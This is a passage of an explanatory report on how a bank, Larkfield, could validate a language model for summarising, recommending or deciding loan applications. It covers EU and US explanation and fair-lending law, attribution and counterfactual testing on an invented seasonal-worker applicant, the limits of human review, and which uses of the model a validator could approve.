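The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result. A formula alone wouldn't be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest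 in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

This right mainly concerns fully automated decisions, but it may also cover some recommendations. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where the lender draws strongly on it. If Larkfield's officers follow nearly every recommendation, its Austrian applicants could argue that the recommendations are automated decisions too.

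Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a high-risk system's output. A refused applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't provide such a right. The Act set a start date of August 2026, so Larkfield has to check how any delay to the high-risk rules affects that date.

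#### Whose reasons count

Under Regulation B, the reasons Larkfield must give for refusing a loan depend on how it uses the model. If an officer decides, the reasons must be factors in the applicant's record that the officer reviewed. If a score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the score puts the applicant in a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

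The CFPB wrote these rules with scorecards in mind, but a recommendation that an officer weighs looks much like a grey band. Larkfield would then have to explain both the recommendation and the officer's view. Letting the model approve loans but never refuse them might not avoid the problem, because every applicant it didn't approve would reach the officer through something like a grey band.

### One refusal explained four ways

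Reyes, an invented applicant in the US, asks Larkfield for $12,000 to buy a car. Reyes works at a fruit-packing plant from May to October, receives unemployment benefit in winter and has never missed a payment. The in-house model recommends refusal, and the officer agrees. The bank could draw the reason for its notice from four places:

| Source of the reason | What the notice would state |
|---|---|
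| Training-data attribution | "The documents with most influence on this decision were credit memos 4,112 and 9,870 and an underwriting manual." |
| Attribution graph | "Internal features for gaps in employment and unstable income raised the probability of refusal." |
| The model's own text | "The applicant appears unreliable." |
| Tests on edited copies of the file | "Temporary or irregular employment." |

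Reyes can't act on the list of memos because they concern other people, and the same ones might rank highly for every seasonal worker who applies. The list also doesn't identify which facts about Reyes mattered. If the model had treated six months of payslips as a full year's income, a notice that gave "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would let Reyes spot the mistake and send the missing payslips. The list of memos would look the same with or without this error.

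Perfect attribution might show where the model learned to associate seasonal work with risk, which is part of why the factor counted against Reyes. But Regulation B doesn't require the lender to include that in the notice.

An attribution graph comes closer because it starts from Reyes's application. It could connect the refusal to the dates on the payslips, and "gaps in employment" is nearly a usable reason. But these graphs often fail to give a useful account, and a feature with a thin arrow can still determine the output. A lender that copied its reasons from a graph could therefore omit a principal reason, which Regulation B forbids. Larkfield would do better to take candidate reasons from the graph and then test them.

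The model's own explanation has a similar weakness. "Unreliable" is too vague for a notice, and a more specific sentence could still be a plausible story written after the fact. Golec and AlabdulJalil reviewed 60 papers in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025) and counted written justifications among the ways to explain credit models. These justifications are easy to read, but the bank has to check that the facts they mention affected the recommendation.

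One way to check is to edit the file and run the model again:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 94 |
| Same yearly income, earned evenly over 12 months | 11 |
| Monthly debt payments $300 lower | 86 |
| Different postcode | 93 |
| Winter benefit replaced by equal payments from private insurance | 58 |

The irregular work matters most, so "temporary or irregular employment", a reason listed on Regulation B's sample form, looks accurate. But the last row shows a serious problem. Regulation B counts unemployment benefit as public assistance. A lender may consider whether such income will continue, but the insurance payments would also stop in spring, so the model is apparently penalising Reyes for the source of the money, which ECOA prohibits. Rewording the notice can't fix that, so Larkfield has to change the model or stop using it for this purpose.

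The top row also matters, because six of 100 applicants with exactly this file would get a different recommendation by chance. The bank can remove the randomness from the model's word choice and keep a copy of each output, but a small change in the file's wording might still reverse the recommendation.

Larkfield could run these tests on the closed vendor model too, and they produce the kind of information the EU court suggested. But they cover only the factors someone thinks to edit. An application with a cover letter also contains spelling, tone and a name, any of which could be a principal reason. Larkfield could limit the model to fifteen listed facts to test them all, but with only those inputs it could use a scorecard instead.

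### The validation file

Larkfield's validator first records whether the bank can obtain each piece of evidence by itself, only with the developer's help, or not at all today. The validator then classifies each gap by what should happen if the evidence stays missing. "Blocks" means the bank shouldn't approve the use, "cover" means another control can make up for the gap, and "ignore" means the gap doesn't matter for this use.

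| Evidence | Closed vendor model | In-house model | Gap: summary | Gap: recommendation | Gap: deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reasons for refusals based on free text | Not today | Not today | Cover | Blocks | Blocks |
| Results of discrimination tests | Obtainable | Obtainable | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Record of all training data | Developer's help | Obtainable | Ignore in the US | Cover in the US | Cover in the US |
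| Defined use and comparison with simpler tools | Obtainable | Obtainable | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Rate of factual errors and omissions | Obtainable | Obtainable | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Comparison with repayment | Obtainable | Obtainable | Ignore | Cover | Blocks |
| Fixed version and notice of updates | Developer's help | Obtainable | Cover | Blocks | Blocks |
| Share of errors that officers catch | Obtainable | Obtainable | Blocks | Blocks | Ignore |
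| Tests of named factors inside the model | Developer's help | Obtainable | Ignore | Cover | Cover |
| Attribution to fine-tuning data, confirmed by retraining | Developer's help | Obtainable | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Attribution to pretraining data, confirmed by retraining | Not today | Not today | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |

#### Gaps in what the law requires

The duty to give accurate reasons most clearly separates a summary from the other uses. An officer who reads the file and decides can state their own reasons, so the bank can cover the gap by making sure officers don't rely on the summary alone. With a recommendation or an automatic refusal, the reasons for the model's output become part of the decision, and the bank has no validated way to find them all. Adding human review afterwards wouldn't correct an inaccurate notice.

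ECOA bans discrimination but does not prescribe tests for it. Still, a bank that hasn't tested a model doesn't know whether it is complying, and it can run the tests on either candidate, so it has no good excuse for missing results. Missing results should block even the use of a model to write summaries, because a summary that dwells on a break in employment for one group and passes over the same break for another can influence the loan officer's decision.

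No US law requires a record of a language model's training data, and SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. The bank can check a summary against the applicant's file, so the model's training data hardly matter for that use. For the other uses, the bank would normally want to know what the model was trained on, but thorough tests on Larkfield's own applicants can make up for the missing information.

In Austria, the AI Act's duties on training data could block the vendor model once they apply, unless the developer cooperates. They could also cover the summary if it profiles applicants. For the in-house model, Larkfield would at least have the record, but it would still have to argue that general web text is relevant to its borrowers.

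#### Gaps in what supervisors expect

The remaining items come from supervisory guidance or ordinary good practice, so Larkfield can depart from them if it has a reason. A missing definition of the model's use should still block approval, because writing one takes almost no effort and the validator can't choose any other test without it.

The rate of factual errors also blocks every use until Larkfield has measured it, since an officer, a scorecard and an automatic decision are all unsafe if the model misreads payslips. Staff can measure the rate by comparing several hundred summaries with the files. They need to look for omissions as well as false statements, because a summary that leaves out that Reyes never missed a payment can mislead even if everything in it is true.

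If the model only writes summaries and makes no predictions, it doesn't make sense to test it against repayment. If it recommends decisions, the bank can limit the harm from weak evidence by letting its existing process make the decisions while it collects more evidence. If the model decides alone, that safeguard is missing, so the bank should have the repayment evidence before deploying it.

Larkfield can manage the risk of unannounced updates to a summary tool by rerunning a fixed set of files each month. Monthly checks are too slow for a tool that recommends loan decisions, because its errors affect applicants immediately and a month of faulty refusals could mean hundreds of inaccurate notices. A vendor that won't guarantee a specific model version is therefore ruled out for that use.

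The bank can't count officers' review as a control unless it knows how many mistakes they catch. If no officer takes part, this requirement doesn't apply, but the bank has a different and larger gap.

Tests of the model's internals could catch a factor that staff can't cleanly edit, such as nationality the model infers from small details. Larkfield can cover most of this gap by comparing results across groups.

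Attribution is the only kind of evidence that the validator can ignore for all three uses. None of the regimes requires it, and its results wouldn't change the approval decision. If the model treats seasonal workers unfairly, Larkfield has to repair it or stop the deployment, whichever documents caused the problem. Attribution could help with the repair. If careful testing finds no unfairness, a list of influential memos adds little.

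### Controls that can stand in for missing evidence

#### Narrower use

The simplest control is to give the model a narrower task. Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, suggest that a lender first decide whether it needs a language model at all. Their flowchart starts with whether the task involves mostly free text that requires deep reading in context. If it doesn't, they recommend simpler software with rules that an auditor can read. They argue for this approach but don't test it. Still, narrowing the task removes some risks by design. For example, a tool that only lists employers and dates can't describe Reyes as unreliable.

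A tool approved for a narrow use tends to be used more widely after launch. Larkfield's collections staff might start using it to decide which late borrowers to call, which could cause new errors and bring the tool under additional laws. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado's rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in their definition of financial services. The bank should therefore enforce the limits on the tool's use in the software, for example by giving collections staff no access.

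#### A scorecard that decides

Larkfield could use the language model to extract facts and its existing scorecard to make the decision. Tavasoli and colleagues recommend a similar split, in which a language model interprets the text and fixed rules make the final classification. The reasons for the notice would then come from the scorecard, and Regulation B already describes how to pick them. One accepted method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed.

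The design works only if the language model passes on facts. In some of the systems that Golec and AlabdulJalil reviewed, a language model instead derives an indicator of credit risk from text and feeds it into a model made of decision trees. That may improve predictions, but it moves the unexplained judgment to an earlier step. If the indicator caused the low score, the true reason for the refusal would be that the language model rated the text as risky, and the applicant would be no better informed.

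Staff can check extracted facts against the documents, so the evidence for this control is easy to collect. Larkfield should count errors separately for unusual files. A salaried applicant's income may be on one payslip, while Reyes's is spread over six months of payslips and a benefit statement. An overall error rate of 1% could hide a rate of 10% for seasonal workers.

#### Retrieved sources

The bank can require every sentence in a summary to link to a line in the application or to a passage of lending policy the system retrieved. An officer can then check a doubtful claim in seconds. The links don't reveal what a summary omits, and they help only if officers open them. Larkfield can log how often officers do so and measure how often the linked line supports the sentence.

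#### Human review

Many banks rely on human review to catch other problems. Morrison Foerster explains that the OCC distinguishes two forms. A "human in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it, while a "human on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Larkfield receives about 200 applications per working day, so one person watching all of them would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

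The evidence that human review works is mixed. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, as loan officers do.

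Human review seems especially weak against discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment on lending and hiring with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. A validator therefore shouldn't accept human review to make up for a failed discrimination test.

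How a bank organises the review matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, for instance by giving their own answer before they saw the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, though participants liked them less. Larkfield could ask officers to read the file and record a view before they see the summary. That would remove much of the time saving, so the bank may want to do this only for likely refusals.

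The bank can also measure how often its officers catch errors by planting some in summaries of closed applications and mixing those summaries into the work queue. Suppose 2% of real summaries, or 1,000 a year, contain a serious error, and officers catch 60% of the planted ones. If real errors are as easy to spot, officers would miss about 400 a year. Larkfield could then compare that number with the number of errors officers make without the tool.

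#### Parallel running

In parallel running, the new model processes real applications while the old process makes every decision, so the new model's mistakes harm no applicant. Suppose the new model would have refused 1,000 people whom Larkfield approved. If 8% of them default within two years, compared with 3% of all approved borrowers, its refusals reflect real risk. Chance alone would typically move the group's rate by only about half a percentage point.

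The method is much weaker for small groups. If 60 of those 1,000 borrowers are seasonal workers, the bank would expect about two defaults at the 3% rate and five at the 8% rate, and chance could easily produce that difference. Parallel running also gives no repayment record for people the old process refused. Because officers don't see the new model's output, the bank learns nothing about how much they would rely on it.

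#### Testing for discrimination

Besides testing edited files, Larkfield should compare error and refusal rates between groups, because an apparently neutral fact can be a proxy for a protected one. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as such proxies. Seasonal farm work, for example, could be a proxy for national origin. For most loans other than mortgages, US lenders generally can't ask about race or national origin, so the bank would have to estimate them from names and addresses, which adds error.

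Federal law on unintended discrimination is changing. Until recently, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group without good reason, even if the lender meant no harm. The CFPB removed these references with effect from 21 July 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with its reading of ECOA, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Two organisations challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

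Larkfield still has good reason to test for unequal effects. An analysis on Mondaq warns lenders not to abandon such tests, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The tests can also uncover proxies, which remain a concern under ECOA.

The bank has to test the whole process as well as each part. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, construct an example with two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. The lender has less information about one of the groups. A cautious system scores each applicant as

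$$\hat r = \mu - \lambda s_g + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated creditworthiness, $s_g$ is the uncertainty for group $g$, $\lambda$ is the weight on caution and $\epsilon$ is random error. Every component gives applicants with the same score the same decision, so every component passes its own check.

The gap in approvals can still be large. Suppose creditworthiness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the bank approves scores above 0, and the penalty for uncertainty is 0.2 for the well-documented group and 0.6 for the other. Ignoring random error, the bank would approve 42% of the first group and 27% of the second. Larkfield's split design could produce the same pattern if the language model marked seasonal incomes as uncertain and the scorecard deducted points for uncertainty.

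### What a careful validator could approve

Larkfield's in-house model has better documentation than the vendor's, but that doesn't make its summaries more accurate, and the vendor's model may well make fewer mistakes. In-house development helps more with recommendations, because the bank can keep the version fixed and retrain the model when a test fails. Neither model can give reliable reasons for refusals based on everything in a free-text application. The decisions below assume that the bank has removed any dependence on public assistance like the one in Reyes's case.

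| Use | Model | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Closed vendor | Approve for facts linked to the file, if officers read the file before refusing anyone | Staff can check the facts, and the officer supplies the reasons |
| Summary | In-house | Approve on the same conditions, if its error rate is no worse | Documented training data can't make up for misread payslips |
| Recommendation | Closed vendor | Reject; offer fact extraction with a scorecard instead | The bank can't validate the reasons, and the vendor may change the model |
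| Recommendation | In-house | Parallel running only | The bank can test and repair a fixed version, but can't yet validate the reasons |
| Deciding alone | Closed vendor | Reject | Refusals would lack validated reasons, and no officer would check them |
| Deciding alone | In-house | Reject; let the scorecard decide from extracted facts | Full access to the weights and data still doesn't yield validated reasons |
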